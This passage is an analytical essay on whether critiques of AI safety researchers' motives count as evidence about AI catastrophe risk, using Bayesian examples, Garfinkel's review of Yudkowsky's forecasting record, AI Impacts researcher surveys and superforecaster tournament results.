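As with the oversensitive smoke alarm, the listener has no reason to go below 5 percent. The fall from 17.4 to 5 percent only cancels an increase that the listener would not have made with better information about the witness, so it isn't evidence of safety, though it may feel like it. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky similarly advised doubting every idea that came from a source that turns out to be untrustworthy, without rejecting those ideas outright.

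Klement reached the same conclusion by asking how people form beliefs. Wishful thinking and magic eight-balls, toys that answer questions at random, are unreliable ways to form a belief. But learning that somebody relied on one doesn't show that their belief is false, because even an eight-ball is right half the time.

An eight-ball is right half the time across all yes-or-no questions, but if it says yes to a claim that had a 5 percent chance of being true, the claim still has a 5 percent chance. Likewise, if a sceptic gave AI catastrophe one chance in a thousand before hearing any warnings, and then learns that all the warnings are worthless as evidence, one in a thousand is still the right estimate. To change it, a defender of the field would have to challenge the prior or supply an argument, not just complain about ad hominems.

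A warning should make the listener less worried if the witness is more likely to give it when the danger is imaginary than when it is real. If 50 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, and a witness warns of 20 percent of the real ones and 60 percent of the imaginary ones, 10 warnings will be correct and 570 will be false. A warning from this witness therefore lowers the probability of danger from 5 percent to 1.7 percent. A double agent in wartime might behave this way, warning of landings on beaches where none will take place. Klement mentions teenagers who are determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and expects such cases to be rare.

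For this to apply to AI, something would have to make researchers quieter when the danger is real than when it isn't. One could imagine governments classifying research on real dangers and leaving the public warnings to people who worry about imaginary ones. But the usual charges against AI safety researchers are anxiety, self-importance and a salary, which would make them too quick to speak up whether or not the danger is real. That brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1 but not below it.

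Klement defines the exception a little differently, as an "anti-reliable" way of forming beliefs, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. By that definition, even the first witness in the example is anti-reliable, since 190 of the 230 warnings, or about 83 percent, are false. Yet a warning from this witness more than triples the probability that the danger is real. Most of the warnings are false because most of the possible dangers are imaginary. Likewise, even if most past warnings of catastrophe were false, a new one could still be a reason to think a catastrophe more likely. Whether it is depends on how often people issue such warnings when there is a danger compared with when there isn't.

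Klement thought that arguments from a belief's origin were much more likely to succeed in supporting the belief than in refuting it. If the best explanation for why people believe something is that it is true, their belief is evidence for it. His example is someone who is convinced that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but can't remember where the conviction came from. MIRI made a similar appeal when it wrote that if people insisted on judging by surface appearances, these looked "pretty good" for its side, and named ten prominent AI researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. Klement points out that such an argument invites a reply that closely resembles the genetic fallacy, because the opponent has to propose another explanation for the belief. Critics are therefore entitled to discuss researchers' motives when somebody offers the researchers' agreement as evidence.

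### Objections that work equally well against the truth

MIRI considered an argument useful if it was more likely to work when its conclusion was true than when it was false. An objection to a claim should therefore work better against false claims than against true ones. The insult to the two clowns in MIRI's example fails this test, because it applies to both the one who is right and the one who is wrong. The arithmetic passes, because it leads to an absurdity only when the claim is false. Subtracting 2 twice from both sides of 2+2=5 gives 0=1, while doing the same to 2+2=4 gives 0=0.

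The test separates some of Cegłowski's objections from others. A person could accuse researchers of a hero complex whether or not AI was dangerous. But his objection that complex minds probably have complex motives challenges a particular step in Bostrom's argument, which somebody should be able to defend if it is sound. MIRI tried to defend it with the example of a corporation that tries to maximise its net present value, a simple goal that leads to a lot of complicated planning. A reader who doubts that corporations are a good model for AI is still disagreeing about AI.

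MIRI also said it was suspicious of outside-view arguments in general, because they are too easy to use against people who hold unusual but correct views. This is too sweeping. If clowns made more arithmetic mistakes than other people, "You are a clown" would be some evidence against a sum that nobody had checked. Arguments from past cases can also pass the test, although they work badly for events that have never happened before. The test is a good reason to ignore a charge that critics could make just as easily whether or not the danger was real. Whether a particular charge fits that description is a question of fact.

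MIRI also listed five propositions and said that it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it stopped believing any one of them:

- An agent can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.
- Other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power.
- AI can use that ability to improve itself, possibly in a feedback loop with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
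- There are strong economic incentives to build autonomous systems that roughly maximise whatever objective people assign them.
- Human empathy and restraint depend partly on special features of the brain, so it would be easier to build a general problem solver without empathy than with it.

A critic could attack any of these five claims without mentioning a researcher. Showing that every safety researcher is a megalomaniac wouldn't make the claims less likely to anyone who had weighed the evidence for them directly.

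### Causes that are also reasons

In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) examines the general form of a debunking remark. He begins with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. If asked why he believes this, he could answer that he remembers the baby's name is Owen. The memory is part of what causes his belief, but it is also a good reason for it. So the remark "You just believe that because the baby is called Owen" would be true without being a criticism.

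So a debunker has to show more than that a belief has a cause. If someone believes AI is dangerous because they found Bostrom's premises convincing, the cause of their belief may also be a reason for it. Anxiety can cause the same belief without being a reason for it. Both causes may apply to the same person. Anxiety might lead someone to pick up Bostrom's book, and the argument in it might then persuade them. In that case the anxiety, like Kekulé's dream, has no bearing on how good the argument is. But anxiety might also make a bad argument seem good, and the person may be unable to tell which has happened.

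This is a difficulty for Yudkowsky's equation, which applies to somebody who knows how good the argument is. Real listeners have only an impression of how good it is, and a critic who has debunked the researchers can try to debunk that impression too. Philosophers disagree about how much this should worry anyone. Suppose you learned that a coin toss inside your head had decided whether you would see a body of evidence as supporting a claim or its opposite. Many philosophers think you should then stop trusting your verdict, even if it happened to be correct. White is among those who have argued against that conclusion. The evidence has not changed, but it is hard to see how you could keep relying on it without relying on the judgment that is now in doubt.

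A reader with a suspected bias usually still judges arguments much better than a coin toss would. A reader who loves science fiction has some reason to be less confident and to go through the argument again, preferably with somebody who doesn't share the taste. Most of what we believe comes from the word of others, as Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*. But a reader who accepts somebody else's verdict on the argument once again needs to know whether that person is reliable.

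## When facts about the speaker still count

Yudkowsky's reply works only for a listener who can assess the whole case for a claim, a condition he set in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. The listener must know enough to follow the technical arguments, which are otherwise "just impressive noises", and must believe they have heard everything the speaker relied on. People who hear about AI risk seldom meet these conditions. They can follow only some of the steps, they see only the reasons somebody chose to publish, and many of the researchers who agree with one another learned from the same few people. Such listeners can still learn something about the risk from facts about the researchers.

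### Half-understood arguments

How much those facts matter depends on how well the listener judges arguments. Consider again the 2,000 surprising claims, the careful expert who mostly endorses claims that have strong arguments, and the biased expert who endorses nearly everything. Suppose good and poor judges both find 90 percent of the strong arguments convincing, but a good judge finds 5 percent of the weak ones convincing and a poor judge 70 percent. If the listener's mistakes are independent of the expert's, the chance that a claim is true is as follows.

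| Listener | Finds the argument convincing | Then learns that a careful expert agrees | Then learns that a biased expert agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 29.6% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Good judge | 22.2% | 27.5% | 22.2% |
| Poor judge | 5.9% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Cannot judge at all | 5% | 12.9% | 5% |

The top row is Yudkowsky's result, where the expert's opinion adds nothing. The poor judge gains little from reading the argument and much more from learning that a careful expert accepts it, so he has good reason to ask whether the expert is careful or biased. But people don't know which row they are in, because a poor judge who has read a weak argument may feel as convinced as a good judge who has read a strong one.

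Scott Alexander's experience with crackpot histories put him near the bottom of the table on that subject. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay he later reposted, he wrote that he now accepts what professors of archaeology say. If somebody gives him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different, he agrees that it makes sense but refuses to change his mind.

Cegłowski used this attitude to justify judging the visitors by their robes, whereas Alexander went back to his prior and to the people who had studied the subject for decades. His advice therefore favours the sceptics only if the relevant experts are sceptical too, which depends on what people outside AI safety think. It also applies to rebuttals, which had convinced Alexander just as easily, so a reader who can't trust their reaction to Bostrom can't trust their reaction to Cegłowski either.

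Alexander reserves this helplessness for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most cases. He thinks people without this defence are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. If nobody ever followed an unusual argument to its conclusion, a real but unfamiliar danger would go unnoticed.

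Readers have disagreed about which mistake is more common. In a 2007 exchange under *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky wrote that people tend to trust authority too much when they can partly evaluate the arguments, and that even experts follow the herd and miss errors in mathematics. A commenter in 2024 thought much of the public now had the opposite problem, because popular cranks explain things well and their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical details. An argument, like a proof, can fail because of one flaw, which somebody who has checked only half of it may miss. Both may be right about different audiences. The warning about half-checked proofs applies well to the case for AI risk, which is a long argument with several steps.

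### Reasons that stay unpublished

The economist Robin Hanson wrote in the first comment on Yudkowsky's essay that only a few technical areas have an audience able to understand a full case with references, and that even there people rarely bother to give one. He said they often present "only a small fraction of what convinced someone". Yudkowsky agreed, but still thought it generally wiser to rely more on argument where possible.

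Hanson's point adds a second path to Yudkowsky's diagram:

truth → unpublished reasons → expert belief

An expert's belief can still be evidence after you know their published argument, because the belief may also rest on unpublished reasons. How much it adds beyond the argument depends on what those reasons are.

A person's own reasons for worrying about AI may be better or worse than the published ones. An engineer who has spent years watching AI systems go wrong may have a sound sense of what they will do next but be unable to put it into a paper. Someone else may start to worry because their friends do, and find Bostrom's premises afterwards. Both would recommend Bostrom's book. A reader who has already assessed the book can learn something more from the engineer's belief but hardly anything from the other person's, and has to know something about each of them to tell the difference.

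This matters most for people who work inside AI companies, because they have seen unreleased models. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and reported what AI's developers believed, few outsiders could check the grounds for that belief, so his honesty and financial interests were relevant, as a witness's are in court. Hanson's comment also limits what a critic achieves by refuting a published argument, because the researcher may have other reasons for the belief.

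### Evidence that an advocate has chosen

An authority who knows of counterevidence may have a motive to leave it out. Alexander's example of the Russian tanks showed that this kind of selection weakens evidence, and a coin example lets us calculate by how much.

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 70 percent of the time. Somebody tosses it three times and gets three heads. The likelihood ratio in favour of the weighted coin is:

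0.7³ / 0.5³ = 0.343 / 0.125 = 2.74

A listener who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the coin is weighted at 73 percent.

Now suppose that an advocate for the weighted coin tosses it ten times, picks out three heads, and keeps quiet about the other seven tosses. The advocate can do this whenever there are at least three heads in the ten. That happens 99.8 percent of the time with the weighted coin and 94.5 percent of the time with the fair one:

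P(at least 3 heads in 10 | weighted) / P(at least 3 heads in 10 | fair) = 0.998 / 0.945 = 1.06

The listener should move from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

The listener sees three heads either way and can't tell from them how they were chosen. An advocate's motives are relevant here because they suggest how much the advocate may have left out. The same goes for published arguments. If a researcher reports one alarming test of an AI model, readers need to know how many tests the researcher ran. If they can't find out, it helps to know whether the researcher usually reports dull results too.

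A listener can take this suspicion too far. If the advocate shows ten heads from ten tosses, nothing has been left out, so the evidence favours the weighted coin by the full 1.4 to the power of 10, or about 29 to 1. Alexander likewise thought that even a partisan would have a plausible case for predicting victory if his side had three times as many soldiers and better generals, since few losing armies have both advantages. An advocate's failure to find good evidence is also informative. If an advocate determined to prove that the coin is weighted can find only two heads in ten tosses, the result favours the fair coin by about 30 to 1. So if well-funded researchers searched for years for signs of a danger and found only feeble examples, their eagerness would make the weakness of those examples more reassuring.

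### Many believers, few witnesses

Whether individual biases matter less when many researchers agree depends on how they came to agree. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) consider a listener who thinks a thunderstorm tomorrow is 50 percent likely. The available weather reports are right 80 percent of the time. A friend, Alex, says that there will be a storm, which raises the listener's estimate to 68 percent. A second friend, Jessie, says the same. The estimate should then rise to 82 percent if the two friends relied on different weather reports, but only to 76 percent if they relied on the same one.

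The difference grows with the number of friends. These figures assume that each weather report is right 80 percent of the time and that each friend passes it on correctly 80 percent of the time. If ten friends with separate reports all predict a storm, the storm is more than 99.9 percent likely. If they all rely on the same report, it is 80 percent likely, because their agreement can only establish what the report said.

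Pilditch and colleagues distinguished three ways sources can depend on one another: sharing evidence, talking to each other and having similar training. All three apply to AI safety researchers. Many have read the same books, and they argue on the same forums, one of which supplied almost all of Berg and colleagues' sample. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that the field's community-building and research reinforce each other through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. A hundred researchers who agree are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent witnesses who agree. They may still be stronger evidence than one researcher, just as Jessie's report added something even when it came from the same source as Alex's.

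It would be useful to know how many independent witnesses they amount to, but there is no general method for working it out. Pilditch and colleagues showed why by adding a third friend, Danny, who hears from Alex and Jessie before reporting to the listener. To weigh Danny's report, the listener has to specify how likely Danny is to predict a storm after each combination of reports from the other two. With Pilditch and colleagues' illustrative probabilities, Danny's prediction raises the listener's estimate from 50 to about 57 percent, whether or not Alex and Jessie shared a weather report. For the estimate to reflect the sharing, the listener would have to choose different probabilities for Danny, and that requires already knowing how much the sharing matters. In real networks, the listener usually doesn't know who has talked to whom either.

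Speakers can help listeners avoid counting the same evidence twice by saying where their beliefs came from. If three neighbours all say that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10 pm, a listener knows that there was one sighting. If they only say that somebody saw a bear, there could have been three. A researcher who says "I was persuaded by Bostrom's book" or "I ran this test myself" helps outsiders in the same way. Agreement among sceptics is also weaker evidence when they got their views from each other, so an engineer who dismisses AI risk because everyone in the office does adds no independent evidence against it.

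### How people respond to attacks on a witness

Psychologists have tested whether people treat an ad hominem as evidence. Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument, predicts that they don't. According to the theory, people evaluate arguments by procedural rules similar to the rules of evidence in court, and an argument that breaks a rule should not change anyone's belief in the conclusion. The theory's supporters had asked people how reasonable they found ad hominem arguments, and the answers seemed to fit the theory.

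Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, ran a version of that experiment that measured how much people's beliefs changed. Pragma-dialectics could not explain the results. Participants were highly sensitive to how relevant the evidence was, and a model based on Bayesian probability could represent their responses. Bhatia and Oaksford doubted that jurors could switch off this sensitivity when a judge tells them to ignore a witness's bad character.

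Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, studied an extreme form of the argument, which condemns an idea because Hitler favoured it. On a Bayesian view, the strength of this argument depends on how much more often Hitler favoured bad ideas than good ones. Across three experiments, participants' evaluations varied with the factors that should matter on this view. Harris and colleagues derived the predictions from probabilities the participants had stated, so they could not adjust any numbers afterwards to improve the fit.

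These results count against the view that people who are influenced by an ad hominem are simply making a logical mistake, but they don't show that the probabilities people start with are accurate. Someone who believes that anxious people usually imagine dangers will take a researcher's warning less seriously after hearing that the researcher is anxious. That person is reasoning consistently, but from a belief that nobody has checked.

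### Whether a judgment replaces the evidence behind it

Readers who have assessed the arguments themselves may still learn that their judgment is unreliable. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, a draft philosophy paper by Brian Weatherson, examines what they should do then. Suppose a woman reads the case for AI risk and judges it sound. Other people can treat her judgment as evidence because she is usually sensible, but if she counts both the case and her judgment of it, she counts the same thing twice. On Yudkowsky's view, the case makes her judgment redundant, so she should count only the case. The opposite view is that once she has judged the case, her only evidence is that somebody with her strengths and weaknesses found it sound.

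The opposite view would help the critics a great deal, because a reader who learned that she is easily frightened would have to discount her conclusion however good the argument was. It also supports the Equal Weight View, on which two equally reliable people who disagree should each think the other just as likely to be right. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill and add a 20 percent tip, and one works out a share of $42 while the other gets $45. Christensen thought each should become about equally confident in the two answers. Weatherson supposed that the bill was $70, so that half is $35 and the tip adds $7, which makes $42. The friend who got $42 still has the arithmetic, which is better evidence than the fact that somebody did it.

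Weatherson's main objection was that the opposite view leads to a regress. If a judgment replaces the evidence, then a second judgment, based on the first, should replace the first, and so on forever. He imagined a baseball fan who knows he is slightly overconfident. By Weatherson's formula, a confidence of 75 percent should be 73. But 73 percent is now the fan's judgment, and the same correction lowers it to 71. If he carries on, he ends up at 50 percent, even when he knows the home team is much stronger and that stronger teams usually win.

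Weatherson also described Helen, a doctor who has been on duty for 12 hours, by which time doctors in the story tend to be too cautious. She thinks a drug is probably right for her patient, but a test could rule out the risk of harm. Weatherson argued that if she corrected for the usual excess of caution, she would skip the test, which would be terrible medicine. This example is less persuasive than the regress. Helen could become more confident in her diagnosis and still order the test, because the possible harm is serious enough to justify checking.

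The regress is a good reason not to let self-doubt erase an argument entirely, but it doesn't restore Yudkowsky's ideal case. Weatherson accepted that people who have reason to doubt whether their evidence supports a conclusion are usually not justified in believing it. His exceptions were basic inferences, such as the step from "it is not true that it isn't raining" to "it is raining". Nothing in the case for AI risk is that simple. A reader who learns that they are prone to alarm should therefore lower their confidence in the case, but only once, not repeatedly until none is left.

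Critics also need a reason to think that the bias exists. The philosopher Thomas Kelly understands bias as a systematic departure from a norm, such as the norm of believing what the evidence supports. If that is right, a critic who calls researchers biased has to say how worried the evidence ought to make them, and showing that they are worried is not enough. Anyone who is sure the risk is small will think that people who keep calling it large are biased, and those people will think the same of the critic. An accusation made on that basis only restates the disagreement. It becomes separate evidence if someone has measured the departure independently, as Lundh and colleagues did by comparing drug trials with different sponsors.

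### Judging forecasters by their forecasts

A person's record of predictions is more direct evidence of their reliability than their motives are. If a forecaster's alarms have come true eight times out of ten for many years, it hardly matters whether vanity or anxiety prompted them. As long as the forecaster's circumstances and subject stay the same, a long record makes motives largely irrelevant, much as a full argument makes authority irrelevant.

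Nobody has a record of correctly predicting human extinction, so critics have to look at related predictions. After Yudkowsky began to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, Ben Garfinkel examined his record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel gave six examples and considered two of them fairly clear failures. In about 1999, when he was around twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to destroy the planet would arrive no later than 2010. In 2001, he expected the AI that his small team was building to "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably in about 2008 or 2010.

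A third example came from a 2008 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement, with little computing power, building an AI that would rewrite itself. He thought it at least plausible that the economy would then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and his view fits what has happened since better. The remaining examples are more open to dispute, including the complaints that Yudkowsky treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive and that he had not publicly acknowledged his mixed record.

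Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is intelligent and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He still thought the risk deserved extremely serious attention, perhaps more than any other threat to humanity's survival, and pointed out that many other experts were worried.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked, so the calculation with the coin applies to them too. Suppose a careful forecaster's bold predictions come true 80 percent of the time and a careless one's 30 percent. If two predictions are chosen at random, both are about 12 times as likely to fail if the forecaster is careless. If a critic searches ten predictions for two failures, the search is only 1.6 times as likely to succeed with the careless forecaster, because even a careful one usually has at least two failures in ten. Garfinkel later explained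 that he had picked the examples that came to mind as the beliefs guiding each stage of Yudkowsky's career. If they were the central ones, they are better evidence than two failures found by searching a long list. But he was not sure he could defend that description, and had dropped it from the post.

In a stronger objection from the post's comments, one AI safety researcher argued that a mixed record comes with doing original work, and that cautious people have cleaner records largely because they make few big claims. On this view, readers should correct Yudkowsky's estimates for overconfidence and still pay close attention to his ideas. Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving unusually accurate probabilities. The first person to take a neglected theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have become attached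 to it. He conceded that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or presented the post simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

Garfinkel's distinction seems right, and which of the two abilities matters more depends on what the listener has to decide. Somebody looking for ideas to investigate can learn from an original thinker whose probabilities are far too high. A funder dividing money between causes also needs the probabilities to be accurate. Another commenter gave the example of work to prevent pandemics that could wipe out humanity. This work can save humanity in only one case in 10,000 if AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, but it keeps more than half its value if the chance is below 50 percent. A funder who takes the first figure from somebody they trust would give up on almost everything except AI, so it matters a great deal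 how often that person's confident predictions have come true.

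## Whether people outside the field reach the same conclusion

If people feared AI only because they were anxious by temperament or had jobs that depend on AI being dangerous, people with neither trait should think the danger negligible. A funder who distrusts the probabilities given by Yudkowsky and his colleagues can check this by asking people outside the field how likely they think the danger is.

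Interviews with insiders can't show whether people outside the field reach the same conclusion. The non-profit Palisade Research released filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds of human extinction to a coin toss, and that Neel Nanda of DeepMind put them at 10 percent or more. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number of safety staff. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong, told viewers to be suspicious of her because DeepMind pays her.

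### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

People who publish on machine learning, the technique behind current AI, are a better group to ask. Most of them don't work on safety, and any bias from their careers is probably towards thinking that AI is harmless. If the critics are right, the typical researcher should put the chance of catastrophe near zero, and only the few who work on safety should put it higher.

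AI Impacts has put the question to AI researchers four times since 2016. In September 2026 it published the newest results, from answers given in December 2024, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

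One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across this and two similar questions, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. People often quote the result loosely. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but the question also covered futures in which people survive but are permanently and severely disempowered.

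Earlier surveys produced lower figures. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, in which researchers gave a median of 5 percent to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which a separate team asked much the same question and got 2 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 edition of the first survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

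| Year of answers | Median chance of a catastrophic outcome | Even odds of machines that outdo people at every task by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2019 (separate team) | 2% | 2060 |
| 2022 | At least 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 and 2019 medians are for "extremely bad" outcomes, the last two are for extinction or disempowerment, and the 2019 team defined the machines a little differently. The figures are also imprecise. Researchers in 2024 estimated that machines could take over every task by 2042 but every occupation only by 2098, and the survey team could not fully explain the gap. If a change of wording can shift estimates that far, the difference between 5 and 10 percent is not very meaningful.

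The 2016 respondents' median estimate of the chance of disaster was 5 percent, though they had not simply adopted the safety field's reasoning. They read an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument about highly advanced AI, and half of them thought it unlikely that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly make themselves smarter, was broadly correct.

AI researchers do not share the safety field's priorities. In the newest survey, 83 percent saw AI's help in spreading false information as a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one and 34 percent a slower one, although 72 percent wanted more safety research. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential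 risk as their main concern. A researcher can think a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance and still worry mostly about something else, but many of these probabilities may also have been quick answers that nobody acts on.

Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, was more sceptical. In December 2024, a quarter of respondents gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more, so he thought the field could not agree on anything. This spread is a good reason not to treat 10 percent as an expert consensus. It doesn't support the claim that only a peculiar minority is worried, since about three quarters of respondents gave at least 1 percent.

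Other surveys cover less severe disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international AI experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But examples of a catastrophe included $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction, and the risks that worried the experts most included environmental harm and unemployment. The study is evidence that experts expect serious trouble from AI, but it provides little evidence about whether they expect the trouble that safety researchers describe.

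### Who chooses to answer

Nine out of ten researchers did not reply to the newest survey, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest. This kind of selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the question to people attending an event at Harvard. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers in 2023.

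It would take very strong selection to explain the researchers' answers away, though. Suppose that only 10 percent of the people invited in 2024 really thought the chance of catastrophe was 10 percent or more. To make up 51 percent of the respondents, they would have to be about nine times as likely to reply as everybody else:

(51 / 49) / (10 / 90) = 9.4

With an overall response rate of 10 percent, about half of the worried researchers would have replied, but only about one in eighteen of the others.

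An invitation that doesn't mention danger is less likely to select people by how worried they are. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly uses data from 2023, says that year's invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and that the group paid people to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent finished the survey, so few people can have quit because it mentioned extinction. Women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and gave less extreme answers in both directions. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, but those who did were more worried than average.

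Some sceptics certainly refused to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the 2023 questions and declined because many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". A tiny informal poll suggested that people with such reasons might make up 10 percent of non-respondents, though AI Impacts thought this unlikely. Even that many would not change the result much. Suppose that 9 percent of everyone invited refused because they thought the risk was zero, and that the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile instead of the 50th.

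A better sample would be more informative than these calculations. In a discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader proposed writing to a random 4,000 researchers and paying each about $100 so that more would reply. The 2024 survey again went to nearly 20,000 people, and the response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent.

The most useful check is a 2023 survey question about how much respondents had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have joined AI safety out of anxiety or to earn a living from it.

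But this check also limits what the surveys can show about the risk. Someone who has barely thought about a question hasn't assessed the arguments, and their answer of 5 percent may be little more than a guess. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, objected that the questions didn't specify how people would die out. AI Impacts also worries that people unused to probabilities say 5 percent when they mean something closer to 0.01 percent. That could explain many of the small answers, but hardly those of the quarter of respondents who gave 25 percent or more in 2024.

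Dietterich also complained that, for some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outdo humans at everything. This matters for those questions, but the one about extinction or disempowerment mentions only "future AI advances". Others objected that AI Impacts has received some of its funding from organisations that promote effective altruism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to extinction from AI. The funding is a reason to read the survey's wording closely, which anyone can do, but it has little bearing on the answers of respondents who didn't know about it.

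### What the less worried experts know

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the experts in Field's study fell into two camps: those who saw AI as a controllable tool and put the chance of disaster low, and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent and put the chance high.

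Defenders of AI safety research will say that people become worried once they understand the arguments. A critic can reply that worried people seek the arguments out, and that anyone who spends long enough with a clever theory is apt to end up believing it, as Scott Alexander did with the crackpot histories he read. Field's result fits both accounts. It is in slight tension with the 2023 survey, where people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else. But the two studies measured different things, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, two groups can share a median of 5 percent even if their answers above and below it differ a good deal.

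### Forecasters with a record

Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate at short-term predictions. They have a reputation for being right and no career in AI to protect, so the critics should accept them as judges. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament on the risks humanity faces this century. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to predict accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's predictions.

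The superforecasters were much closer to the critics' view. According to Longterm Wiki, which collects research on such risks, their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent for the experts. The two groups' estimates barely converged after months of structured debate.

By the middle of 2025, organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects ranging from renewable energy to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but superforecasters underestimated its progress more. On average, superforecasters had given the AI advances that took place a probability of 9.7 percent, while experts had given 24.6 percent.

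This counts against the sceptics on the speed of progress, but it should raise a funder's estimate of the risk only slightly. A funder who trusted both groups equally might average their figures for extinction and get 1.7 percent. The experts' forecasts made the advances about 2.5 times as probable as the sceptics' forecasts did. Mistakes about AI progress tend to go together, so the funder would treat the advances as a single observation and give the experts 2.5 times as much weight as the sceptics, which would raise the average to 2.3 percent. Even this increase assumes that being right about three years of progress makes somebody a better judge of extinction, but a person could expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep control.

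The institute then tried to find out why the groups disagreed. It brought together experts in relevant subjects who were concerned about AI and sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. They worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither side changed its views much during the project. The answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about a twentieth of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

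The two sides examined the same arguments and expected the same events to matter, but their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. The cause was presumably their priors, or how far they trusted a long chain of reasoning about something nobody has seen. Neither side moved towards the other's view. One would expect the concerned to have done so if debate had exposed their concern as a product of temperament, and the sceptics to have done so if the arguments were as compelling as the field believes.

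Forecasters may also give low estimates because they expect somebody to deal with the danger. A reader of Hanania pointed out that optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will restrict or ban the technology. If so, their optimism is not a reason for governments to do nothing or for a funder to stop paying for prevention.

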